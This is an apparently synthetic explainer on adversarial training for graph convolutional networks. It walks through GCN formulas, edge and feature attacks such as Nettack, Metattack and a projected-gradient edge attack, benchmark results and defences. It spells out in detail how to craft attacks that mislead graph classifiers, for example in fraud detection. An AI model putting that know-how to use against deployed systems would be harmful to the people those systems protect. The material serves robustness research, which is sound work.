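# Adversarial training as a defence for graph convolutional networks

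## Graph convolutional networks, attacks on them, and adversarial training

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph by repeatedly averaging each node's features with those of its neighbours and applying learned weights to the result. GCNs are a type of graph neural network (GNN), and all GNNs pass information along edges. Typical uses include sorting scientific papers by topic and predicting the type of a customer in an online shop or the role of a protein. Because the prediction for a node depends on its neighbours, an attacker can change it by adding or removing a few edges. Adversarial training tries to prevent this. At each training step, an algorithm perturbs the graph to raise the current network's loss, and the network then learns from the perturbed graph. The method comes from image classification, where it is one of the few defences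 that have remained effective, but its record on graphs is more disputed.

### Classifying papers by their citations

The standard example is Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven research topics and has 1,433 features, one for each word in a dictionary. *Simple Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) describes these features as a vector of zeros and ones, with a one for each word that occurs in the Cora paper. On Cora, node classification means predicting the topics of most papers from the words, the links and the known topics of a few.

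The input consists of two matrices. The feature matrix X has a row for each paper and a column for each word. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each paper, and its entry for papers i and j is 1 if they share an edge and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually ignore the direction of citations, which makes A symmetric.

The links improve accuracy considerably. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) compared their GCN with an otherwise similar network that uses only the words. On Cora, the words alone gave 55.1% accuracy and the GCN 81.5%. The gap was smaller on PubMed, a larger citation graph of medical papers, where the figures were 71.4% and 79.0%. The links help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. Graphs of this kind are called homophilic, while graphs in which most edges join nodes of different classes are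 called heterophilic. An attacker who changes Cora's edges is therefore corrupting the part of the input that adds about 26 points of accuracy.

### The two-layer network

Kipf and Welling's network is a single formula:

Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W1) W2)

The matrix Â is a normalised version of the adjacency matrix. To build it, one first adds the identity matrix I to A, which links every node to itself so that a paper keeps some of its own features when it averages. Let D be the diagonal matrix of node degrees, counting these self-links. Then

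Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2)

so the entry of Â for two linked nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are their degrees. Take a paper with three citation links, whose degree is 4 with the self-link. Its own features get a weight of 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has degree 2 and gets a weight of 1/√8, about 0.35. A neighbour with 49 links has degree 50 and gets about 0.07. Multiplying by Â is thus a weighted sum over a node and its neighbours, in which heavily linked neighbours count for less.

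The formula is computed from the inside out. The weight matrix W1 turns each paper's 1,433 word entries into a short list of numbers, 16 of them in Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora. Â mixes each list with the lists of the neighbouring papers. The function σ, usually ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to one linear map. W2 turns the 16 numbers into seven scores, one per topic, and Â mixes the scores across neighbours again. Softmax then converts each paper's scores into probabilities that add up to one. The result Z has 2,708 rows and seven columns, and each paper's predicted topic is the column with the largest entry in its row. The two weight matrices together hold about 23,000 numbers, which are the same for every node.

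Each multiplication by Â moves information along one edge. After the first, a paper's numbers depend on its direct neighbours, and after the second, which is the last, they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours. The words in a paper three links away can't affect the prediction, although a distant edge can still affect it slightly by changing the degree, and so the weight, of a node two hops away. Adding an edge to a paper makes its prediction depend on both the paper at the other end and that paper's neighbours.

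*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 70.8% accuracy for a one-layer GCN and 79.8% for a two-layer one. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers and had trouble training plain networks deeper than seven. Most work on attacks and defences uses two-layer networks.

### Few labels, and nodes that arrive later

Training adjusts W1 and W2 so that the network gives the known topics higher probability. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ ln Zᵢ,ᵧ, summed over only the labelled nodes, where Zᵢ,ᵧ is the probability that the network gives to node i's true class y. Cora's usual split has 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in total. The label rate, the share of nodes whose class is known during training, is about 5%. PubMed has three classes and 19,717 papers, so 20 labels per class gives 60 labelled nodes and a label rate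 of 0.3%.

This is semi-supervised learning, because the unlabelled papers don't contribute to the loss directly, but their words affect it through the averaging. Robustness studies use different label rates, so their accuracy figures are seldom directly comparable. For instance, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) trains on 10% of the nodes, and *GraphDefense* (Wang, Liu and Hsieh, 2019) trains on 15%.

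The set-up just described is called transductive because the papers to be classified are already in the graph during training, with their words and links but without their topics. In the inductive setting, the nodes to be classified join the graph only after training. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, argued that working systems mostly face the inductive setting, since new posts, users and videos arrive all the time. A GCN can also be used in this setting. The sizes of W1 and W2 depend on the number of features and classes, not the number of nodes, so one can compute a new Â for the enlarged graph and apply the old weights. Hamilton and colleagues' own method, GraphSAGE, averages over a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, which also limits the memory needed for each batch of nodes.

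Whether the setting is transductive or inductive greatly affects what a robustness test measures. A transductive model is trained on the clean version of the graph that the attacker later alters, while an inductive model is trained without any of its test nodes.

### Attacks and budgets

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) mentions spammers who add false information to social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews as people with a motive to mislead such networks. An attacker can change the edges (a structure attack) or the node features (a feature attack), and a handful of changes can be enough. Zügner and colleagues call an attack direct when the changes are made at the target node itself, and an influencer attack when they are confined to other nodes. For example, a fraudster might hijack several accounts to change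 how the network classifies another.

Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the network's weights are fixed, while a poisoning attack changes it before training, so that the network learns its weights from the corrupted graph. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to anticipate which weights the network will learn from each possible corruption. Zügner and colleagues considered it the more natural threat in the transductive setting, where training and test nodes are in one graph and the model has to be fitted to whatever that graph contains. Most work on graphs uses adversarial training as a defence against evasion.

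An attacker with unlimited changes could rewrite the whole graph, so every study sets a budget, the most changes the attacker may make. Write A′ and X′ for the perturbed matrices. Zügner and colleagues' condition, which Ngo and colleagues still use in 2026, is

Σ |X − X′| + Σ |A − A′| ≤ Δ

where the first sum runs over all feature entries and the second counts each pair of nodes once. With zeros and ones throughout, the left-hand side is simply the number of flipped entries.

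A global budget applies this limit to the whole graph, often as a percentage of its edges. On Cora, 5% comes to 271 edge changes, and a global budget alone would let the attacker make dozens of them to a single paper's edges. A local budget limits the changes at each node, which matters because most nodes in citation graphs have few edges. In Cora-ML, a close relative of Cora, the average degree is 5.68 and most nodes have fewer than three edges, according to *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023). Three changes can replace such a node's neighbourhood. On most graphs, Gosch and colleagues therefore set the local budget at half the node's degree, rounded down, which allows one change to a node with three edges and none to a node with one.

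Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker knows its weights, while a grey-box attacker knows the training data and can build a substitute network to develop the attack on. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use, and is the most demanding test of its robustness.

### Training against the worst case

The usual statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a study of image classifiers. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on examples x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues replaced this with a min-max problem:

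min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a perturbation, S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and E is the average over examples. For images, S typically allows every pixel to change by a small amount. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most while the weights are fixed. Training is the outer minimisation, which adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. If it is small, no permitted attack can do much damage.

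That guarantee depends on finding the maximum, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into S if it has left, and repeats. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured from this that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to find a much higher loss. This evidence is for images, and a set of permitted edge changes has a very different shape.

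Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, carried the min-max problem over to edges. In Gosch and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, it reads

min over θ of max over G′ in B(G) of Σ ℓ(f(G′)ᵢ, yᵢ)

where G is the clean graph, B(G) is the set of graphs within the attacker's budget, f(G′)ᵢ is the network's prediction for node i on the perturbed graph G′, ℓ is the loss at one node, and the sum runs over the labelled nodes.

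Training alternates between attacking the graph and updating the network's weights. Gosch and colleagues first train for ten rounds on the clean graph, so that the attack has a sensible network to work against. In each later round, an attack of 20 gradient steps produces a new perturbed graph for the current weights, and the algorithm uses the loss on that graph to update the weights once. It also attacks a held-out set of labelled validation nodes and keeps the weights that perform best under attack. Each round needs a new attack because updating the weights changes which perturbed graph is most damaging. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, since each weight update needs at least 20 additional gradient computations.

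### What graphs make harder

An attacker can only add or delete edges, not change them slightly as one can with pixels. The gradient with respect to an entry of A, however, measures the effect of an infinitesimal change. Finding the exact best set of edges to flip is a combinatorial problem, and even Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes to choose from. Methods for edges therefore have to treat edges as fractional temporarily or choose flips greedily. It is also harder to decide which changes are small enough to count, because people can look at two images and judge whether they still show the same thing, but can hardly do so with two graphs of several thousand nodes.

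Nodes also depend on one another. Each image in a training set gets its own perturbation, so the inner problem splits into many small ones, whereas all the labelled nodes in a graph share a single perturbed version of it. An added edge may alter the predictions for any node within two hops of either end, and changes aimed at different nodes count against the same global budget. Zügner and colleagues noted that this dependence could in principle make predictions more robust, because each rests on many nodes rather than a single input, or less robust, because a single manipulation might spread.

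The shortage of labels also limits adversarial training. The training loss covers only labelled nodes, and a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on nodes within two hops, so an attack on that loss concentrates on the surroundings of the labelled nodes and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Adversarial training can still affect predictions elsewhere, because all nodes share the weights W1 and W2. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that it cannot help a test node, which may be four hops from the nearest labelled one. But the network is not trained against perturbations in most of the graph, and this is a serious limitation on PubMed, where only 60 of 19,717 nodes are labelled. To address it, Wang and colleagues fill in the missing labels with pseudo-labels, which are an earlier model's predictions.

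### The graphs used for testing

Papers in this area often use the same few datasets. The sizes below come from Kipf and Welling for the three small citation graphs, *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) for ogbn-arxiv, and Wang and colleagues for Reddit. Reddit's features and classes are from *Residual or Gate?* (2019).

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Usual label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
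| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 5.2% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 3.6% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 0.3% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 | 54% |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 41 | 602 | 65% |

Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are citation graphs built for transductive learning, though holding back some of their nodes allows an inductive test. Cora-ML is a separate citation graph from the same collection as Cora, and somewhat denser.

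The nodes of ogbn-arxiv are computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv, and the classes are their subject areas. The training set contains papers up to 2017, the validation set those from 2018, and the test set later ones. This split is slightly harder than a random one, as a GCN reached 71.7% accuracy on the later papers and 73.5% when the same proportions were drawn at random.

Reddit is a graph of posts from September 2014, which Hamilton and colleagues assembled to test inductive learning. Two posts share an edge if the same user commented on both, and each post's class is the community in which it appeared. Models train on posts from the first 20 days, and later posts stay hidden during training. Hamilton and colleagues report an average degree of 492, which would mean about 57 million edges. The table's 11.6 million edges give an average closer to 100, so the later papers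 that report this figure appear to use a version of the graph with fewer edges.

Ngo and colleagues still use the small graphs Cora, Citeseer and PubMed in their 2026 benchmark, together with two heterophilic graphs and one large graph from the Open Graph Benchmark. They note that many attacks and defences do not scale to large graphs.

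## How a few changed edges or features mislead the network

A GCN averages over a node's neighbours, so a single new neighbour with an extreme value can change the node's prediction. How much it changes depends mostly on how many neighbours the node already has.

### One added edge

Suppose an attacker wants the network to misclassify one target node. In a simplified model, each node has a score for how far its features favour the target's true class over the strongest rival class. The network averages the scores of the target and its neighbours and classifies the target correctly if the mean is positive. This model omits the degree weights and the second layer of a real GCN but keeps the averaging.

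A target scoring 0.4 and its two neighbours, scoring 0.5 and 0.3, have a mean score of 0.4. If the attacker adds an edge to a node scoring −2, the mean becomes (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 2)/4 = −0.2, and the network picks the wrong class. If the target has 20 neighbours and all 21 nodes score 0.4, the same edge lowers the mean only to (8.4 − 2)/22, or about 0.29, and the attacker would need five such edges to make it negative. In general, if a target and its d neighbours all score m, the mean stays positive after the attacker adds edges to k nodes scoring −b as long as kb is less than (d + 1)m. The number of edges the attacker needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of neighbours.

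Deleting edges does much less harm than adding them. Removing the neighbour that scores 0.5 lowers the first target's mean to 0.35, and removing both neighbours leaves the target's own score of 0.4. A deletion can only remove a score that is already in the average, and in a homophilic graph most of those scores have the same sign. An addition can bring in the most damaging node from anywhere in the graph, and a typical Cora paper has about four neighbours and 2,700 non-neighbours. Deletions are dangerous mainly for nodes whose own features are misleading. If a target scores −0.3 and its two neighbours score 0.5 each, the mean is 0.23, but deleting both edges leaves −0.3.

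A GCN gives less weight to neighbours with many links, so an added edge does more harm, other things being equal, if the new neighbour has few other links.

### Changing only features

To move the first target's mean from 0.4 to −0.2 without touching any edges, the attacker has to lower the three scores by 1.8 in total, either by taking 0.6 off each node or by lowering the target alone from 0.4 to −1.4. Cora's features are single words, so the number of words the attacker must change depends on how far each one can move a score. If the most effective words move it by 0.3 each, the attacker needs six of them to match the effect of one edge. For the target with 20 neighbours, matching the edge's smaller effect takes eight words, and changing the prediction takes more than 28.

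The arithmetic is similar in a GCN without the nonlinear function σ. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) write the change in the output caused by a feature change ΔX as Â^L ΔX W, where L is the number of layers and W is the product of the weight matrices. In a two-layer network, a changed word at node u affects the target in proportion to both the entry of Â² for the target and u and the difference between the word's weights for the wrong class and the right one. An added edge changes Â, which brings in all of another node's words at once.

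Mafi and colleagues also derived the best way to spread feature changes over a whole graph when the changes can take any value and only their total size is limited. The change at each node should be proportional to the square root of its degree, counting the self-link. A well-connected node is therefore hard to mislead but a good place to make changes, because its features reach many other nodes. However, their formula maximises the shift in the network's outputs rather than the number of misclassified nodes.

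### Nettack and Metattack

In 2018, Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, the first attack on GCNs that changes both edges and features. It attacks one target node at a time. As a substitute for the real network, it trains a two-layer GCN without σ, so the class scores before the softmax are Â²XW. For every permitted edge flip and word flip, it computes how far the highest-scoring wrong class would lead the target's original class. It makes the most damaging change and repeats until the budget runs out. Recomputing Â² for each candidate edge would be slow, so Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time.

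Nettack's changes must also be hard to notice. It may add or remove an edge only if a statistical test can barely distinguish the new distribution of node degrees from the old one. It may add a word to a paper only if that word often occurs with words the paper already contains. Under this rule, the words it changed in papers on neural networks included "bayesian" and "probability", whereas without the rule they included "david" and "accomplished".

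For each trial, Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets that the network had classified correctly. Ten had the largest margin (the lead of the true class over the next most likely class), ten had the smallest, and 20 were chosen at random. A few changes greatly reduced accuracy on these targets, even after retraining on the altered graph. The same changes misled other kinds of network.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, attacked the accuracy of the whole network instead of single nodes. Their method, usually called Metattack, is a poisoning attack that treats each entry of A as a setting of the training procedure, much like a learning rate. The algorithm trains a substitute network for 100 gradient steps, then differentiates back through all of them to get the meta-gradient, which is the effect of each entry on the loss after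 training. It reverses the sign for existing edges, because they can only be deleted. It then adds or deletes the edge between the pair of nodes with the highest value and retrains the substitute before choosing the next change. The attacker doesn't know the classes of the test nodes, so the strongest version uses a model's predictions for them as pseudo-labels.

When Metattack changed 5% of the edges, a GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer. On Citeseer the attacked GCN did worse than a classifier that ignored the graph and used only the words. About 81% of the changes on Cora-ML were additions, and 71% of the changes were additions that joined nodes of different classes, which fits the averaging example. The classes of the two nodes are only part of the explanation, however. Zügner and Günnemann also tested a method that knows every node's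 class and randomly deletes edges within classes or adds edges between them, and this method raised the error on Cora-ML only to 18.0%.

Most of Metattack's damage comes through the learned weights. In one test, Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of Cora-ML's edges. Weights trained on the clean graph still gave 83% accuracy on the altered graph, against 85% on the clean one. Weights trained on the altered graph gave only 52%, even on the clean graph. Metattack's graphs are therefore a poor test of a defence against evasion, because even an undefended GCN trained on clean data looks robust on them.

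### The 2026 benchmark

Each of these studies used its own targets, data splits and network settings. In May 2026 Ngo and colleagues published a comparison of six attacks and a simple baseline of their own, all under one procedure. The comparison took 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were for choosing hyperparameters such as the number of layers and the learning rate. For a GCN alone they tried 2,187 combinations on each data split. They chose the combination that did best on clean validation data before any attack, as someone deploying a network would.

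They drew five random splits of each of the smaller graphs and repeated each experiment three times per split. In every run they attacked 50 correctly classified nodes, one at a time, with a budget of one to five changes per node. Ten targets had the highest degree, ten the lowest, ten the largest margin, ten the smallest, and ten were random. The table gives the percentage of targets that an undefended GCN misclassified under evasion attacks on edges.

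| Graph | Strongest attack, 1 edge | Nettack, 1 edge | Nettack, 5 edges | Simple baseline, 1 edge | Simple baseline, 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.1 (PR-BCD) | 29.6 | 63.7 | 13.2 | 32.1 |
| Citeseer | 34.5 (PR-BCD) | 28.1 | 59.7 | 15.2 | 42.1 |
| PubMed | 35.9 (GOttack) | 33.7 | 58.7 | 10.9 | 23.6 |

PR-BCD is a gradient-based attack designed for large graphs. GOttack works like Nettack but is limited to edges to nodes in certain structural positions. One changed edge was enough to mislead the network on about a third of the targets. The selection of targets deliberately over-represents extreme nodes and each target has its own attack budget, so this share is not an error rate for the whole graph.

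Poisoning was somewhat more effective than evasion. Averaged over the three graphs and four types of undefended network, Nettack's success rate with one changed edge was 27.8% for evasion and 32.5% for poisoning.

Using fixed hyperparameters instead of tuning them changed the measured success of an attack by 5 percentage points on average and by up to 19. Tuned networks were generally easier to attack than those with fixed hyperparameters on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to attack on PubMed.

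### Well-connected nodes are harder targets

The attacks misled undefended networks in only 5% to 28% of cases when they targeted the highest-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues also broke down the results of three of the strongest attacks by degree. On Cora, the average misclassification rate was 88% for nodes with one edge, 61% for those with five, 31% for those with ten and 6% for those with 14. On Citeseer, it fell similarly, from 84% to zero. The rate declined overall, as the averaging example predicts, but not steadily. Cora nodes with 12 edges had a rate of 47%, though the results for such nodes varied widely.

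Nettack's usual 40 targets include no group chosen for high degree, and most nodes in citation graphs have few edges. Studies that copied this selection therefore made attacks look stronger than they would on a graph with many well-connected nodes. When Ngo and colleagues added degree to the selection criteria, success rates fell by about 10 points on average. The largest drop they point out was 26 points, for PR-BCD with three changes on PubMed.

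A defender can also use degree to decide which nodes to label. Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, noticed that a GCN was more often right about nodes with many neighbours in the training set. They compared the usual random choice of training nodes with choosing the highest-degree nodes of each class, and with choosing nodes so that as many others as possible had a labelled neighbour. With 10% of the nodes labelled in each case, an attacker often needed two to four times as many changes to reach the same success rate against the two alternatives as against random choice. Labelling more random nodes did not reliably give the same protection. The method only works when the defender can choose which nodes to label.

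### A simple attack that beats stronger ones

The baseline in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, L1D-RND, decides at random whether to add or remove an edge at the target. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that aren't linked to the target and picks the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the edge to the one whose surroundings have the largest total of feature values. It uses no gradients, class labels or substitute network.

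The baseline was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended GCNs on the citation graphs. This may be partly because a GCN gives little weight to a new neighbour with many links. Against defended networks, however, the baseline had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion comparisons. It did best against GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the data and rewards consistent predictions. With two changes per target on Cora, it misled GRAND on 63% of targets and an undefended GCN on 23%.

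The published attacks chose their changes using an undefended substitute network, so they may have failed against defended networks partly because the substitute was a poor match. An adaptive version of PR-BCD gave similar results, but the benchmark included no attacks designed for the specific mechanism of each defence. In any case, GRAND's result shows that a defence can hold up fairly well against optimised attacks and still fail against a crude one.

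### Heterophilic graphs and feature attacks

The attacks ranked very differently on Squirrel and Chameleon, two heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages joined by hyperlinks. With one edge changed, Nettack misled a GCN on only 2% of targets on Squirrel and 3% on Chameleon. FGA, a simpler attack that follows the gradient of the loss, succeeded on 62% of targets on both graphs, and PR-BCD reached 70% on Squirrel.

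Squirrel's nodes have more than 40 links on average, so averaging over neighbours would not by itself predict such high rates. The tuning could also select networks that take the sum or the maximum over neighbours instead of the mean, which may explain them. With a maximum, one new neighbour can override all the others. Across all attacks and undefended networks, the first edge did more damage on heterophilic graphs than on homophilic ones (34% of targets against 28%), but five edges did less (47% against 52%).

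A low misclassification rate on these graphs can also be misleading. GNNGuard, which gives little or no weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, was the best defence on the citation graphs. On Chameleon, every attack on it scored zero because it had removed all the edges, leaving none for an edge attack to exploit.

In an appendix, Ngo and colleagues test feature versions of five of the attacks on the three citation graphs. The success rates are close to those for edges. With a budget of one, the strongest feature attack misled a GCN on 31% of targets in Cora, compared with 32% for the strongest edge attack. Degree mattered even more, with average success rates of 95% on low-degree nodes and 12% on high-degree ones.

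The similarity is surprising, since in the averaging example one edge affects the result as much as several words. Single words may have more effect in a trained network than the example assumes. But the appendix describes the feature versions only briefly, and they may also have changed edges, so the similarity is weak evidence that features are as easy to exploit as edges.

### Attacks that ran out of time or memory

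Only L1D-RND, PR-BCD and an attack called SGA finished on ogbn-arxiv, even though the graph is small by industrial standards and Ngo and colleagues allowed up to 120 hours per experiment. FGA and the PGD edge attack store a value for every pair of nodes. For ogbn-arxiv, these roughly 29 billion values need more than 100 gigabytes of memory, and the graphics cards used had 44.

Nettack fits in memory but takes about 21 minutes to choose one edge for one target, or more than 17 hours for a set of 50. SGA takes about half a second per target once its substitute network is trained, because it searches only a small subgraph around the node. It was also the most effective of the three, misleading a GCN on 37% of targets with one edge and 59% with five. Speed matters even more in adversarial training, which needs a new attack at every step.

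### The defences in the benchmark

Ngo and colleagues tested nine defences, none of which is adversarial training. Jaccard-GCN and GARNET clean the graph before training. GNNGuard, RobustGCN, ElasticGNN and RUNG change how the network combines a node's neighbours. GRAND, GCORN and NoisyGNN alter the training, but they use random perturbations or constraints on the weights rather than perturbations computed to raise the loss.

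Ngo and colleagues deliberately excluded adversarial training, along with the other methods in a category they call "robust training", because these methods need the clean graph, which a defender usually doesn't have after a poisoning attack. That is a good reason to leave them out of the poisoning tests, but every network in the evasion tests trains on the clean graph, so the benchmark could have included adversarial training there.

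## Training against gradient-based edge attacks

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) made the earliest attempt at adversarial training on graphs in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. They deleted random edges at each training step, without computing any attacks, so the network learned from a slightly different graph each time. Accuracy under attack rose by about one percentage point. A year later, Xu and colleagues replaced the random deletions with edge changes found by gradient steps and reported a gain of six points on Cora.

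### Dropping edges at random

Dai and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who targeted one test node at a time and could delete a single edge within two hops of it. There were so few possible deletions that the researchers could try them all and find the exact worst case. This exhaustive search lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 70.7%. GradArgmax, a white-box attack that picks the edge by its gradient, lowered it to 71.3%.

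The table compares accuracy (in %) under GradArgmax with and without edge dropping. Finance is a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards from one day of online shopping, and the network's task is to detect abnormal transactions.

| Graph | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Edge dropping, clean | Edge dropping, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 63.0 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
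| Cora | 81.0 | 71.3 | 81.7 | 72.5 |
| PubMed | 79.9 | 72.4 | 79.5 | 72.4 |
| Finance | 88.7 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 |

On Cora, accuracy under attack rose by 1.2 points, but accuracy on the clean graph also rose by 0.7 points. On PubMed there was no gain. Dai and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so chance may explain part of these small differences. They called the improvement not significant in scale, but worth having from a method that needs so little computation.

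Random edge dropping trains the network for the average deletion, while an attacker looks for the most damaging one. It also never adds edges, although added edges usually do more damage than deleted ones. When Wang and colleagues later allowed 100 edge changes per group of 100 Cora nodes, the accuracy of a network trained with edge dropping fell from 83% to 47%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe edge dropping as the earliest and most primitive way of perturbing a graph in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*.

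### A variable for every pair of nodes

To train against the worst case, one needs an attack that can search all possible edge changes quickly. Xu and colleagues gave each pair of nodes i and j a variable sᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the attacker flips that pair and 0 otherwise. The perturbed adjacency matrix is then

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ + (1 − 2Aᵢⱼ) sᵢⱼ

If the pair has an edge, Aᵢⱼ is 1 and the formula gives 1 − sᵢⱼ, so setting sᵢⱼ to 1 deletes the edge. If the pair has no edge, the formula gives sᵢⱼ, so setting it to 1 adds an edge. Cora has about 3.7 million of these variables, and with a 5% budget the attacker can set at most 271 of them to 1.

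Choosing the best 271 edge changes directly is infeasible, so Xu and colleagues let each variable take any value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 reduces the strength of an existing edge to 0.7 or creates a new edge of strength 0.3. A GCN can average over partial edges as well as whole ones, and its loss changes smoothly with every variable. The budget becomes a limit on the sum of the variables.

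The attack starts from initial values and repeats two operations. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the variables and moves each one in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects the result, replacing it with the nearest set of values that are within the budget and between 0 and 1. The step size shrinks with the step number t as 200/√t.

Xu and colleagues tried two losses for the attack. The first is the usual cross-entropy, which keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so the attack may waste edge changes on nodes that the network already misclassifies. The second is the margin between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, with a cut-off once the wrong class leads by a set amount.

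### Projecting onto the budget

Xu and colleagues proved that the projection has a simple form. If clipping every value to between 0 and 1 brings the total within the budget, nothing more is needed. Otherwise, one subtracts the same number μ from every value before clipping, with μ chosen so that the total after clipping equals the budget.

Take four pairs of nodes and a budget of two flips.

| Pair | Before the gradient step | After it | Clipped only | Minus 0.25, then clipped |
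|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Clipping alone leaves a total of 2.5, which is over the budget. Subtracting 0.25 before clipping brings the total to 2. The third pair loses value even though its gradient was zero, because the first two pairs now take up more of the budget.

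The algorithm finds μ by bisection, which works because the total never increases as μ rises. The search starts between −1.2 (the smallest value minus one, where every pair would be clipped to 1) and 1.4 (the largest value, where every pair would be clipped to 0). The midpoint, 0.1, gives a total of 2.3, which is too high, so μ must be larger. The next midpoint, 0.75, gives 0.8, which is too low. The next two, 0.425 and 0.2625, give 1.625 and 1.975. About 18 halvings locate μ to within 0.00001. Each halving requires one pass over the variables and no further gradient computation.

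### Getting back to whole edges

After the last step, most variables that matter are still fractions, but an attacker can't add 0.65 of an edge. Xu and colleagues therefore treat each value as the probability of flipping that pair. They randomly draw 20 sets of flips, discard those that exceed the budget, and keep the most damaging of the rest.

In the example, every draw flips the first pair and none flips the fourth. About 42% of draws flip the first and second pairs, 12% flip the first and third, and 23% flip only the first. The remaining 23% flip all three, which is over the budget, so the algorithm discards them. In general, the expected number of flips is at most the budget, so at least half of the draws are usable, and a set of 20 draws is almost certain to include several usable ones.

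This procedure does not limit the changes at any one node. According to a note in the code of greatx, a software library of graph attacks, the attack may leave some nodes without any edges.

At a budget of 5%, the attack raised an undefended GCN's error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0% with the cross-entropy loss and to 27.8% with the margin loss. A greedy version of Metattack, which doesn't simulate retraining, raised it to 25.2%. On Citeseer, the three attacks raised the error from 28.9% to 36.0%, 37.1% and 34.6% respectively. Updating all the pairs together raised the error more than choosing edges greedily, at least on these two graphs. In these tests, the attacker used another network's predictions for the test nodes in place of their true classes.

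### The training loop

In each training iteration, Xu and colleagues run 20 steps of this attack, starting from the previous iteration's perturbation. They then take one gradient step on the weights with a learning rate of 0.01. Running several attack steps per weight update makes training more stable.

Adversarial training ran for 1,000 iterations, whereas ordinary training needed about 200. Each iteration computed 20 gradients for the attack and one for the weights, for a total of 21,000, roughly a hundred times as many as usual. The attack also stores a value for every pair of nodes, so it cannot be used on large graphs.

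Xu and colleagues doubled the hidden units from 16 to 32, following Mądry and colleagues' finding that image classifiers need more capacity to fit perturbed data. They report no separate test of the larger network, so it isn't clear how much the extra units contributed.

Xu and colleagues' code for the study, *GCN ADV Train* (2019), makes up for the shortage of labels by first training an ordinary GCN and using its predictions as pseudo-labels. Gosch and colleagues later traced most of the robustness gain to this kind of self-training.

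### Why the order of min and max matters

Xu and colleagues also designed an attack on networks that retrain after the graph has changed. It optimizes the same loss over the same variables as adversarial training, the weights and the perturbation, but in the opposite order. In adversarial training, the defender fixes the weights before the attacker picks the worst perturbation for them, as in an evasion attack. The retraining attack has the attacker commit to a perturbation first, and the defender then picks the best weights for it, as in poisoning.

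A toy case with two possible settings of the weights and two possible perturbations illustrates the difference. The entries are losses.

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weights B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the defender chooses first, weights A lead to a loss of 0.9 and weights B to 0.8, so the best the defender can do is 0.8. If the attacker chooses first, the defender answers perturbation 1 with weights A and perturbation 2 with weights B, and the loss is at most 0.3. Going second is an advantage, and this holds for any loss function L:

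min over W of max over s of L(s, W) ≥ max over s of min over W of L(s, W)

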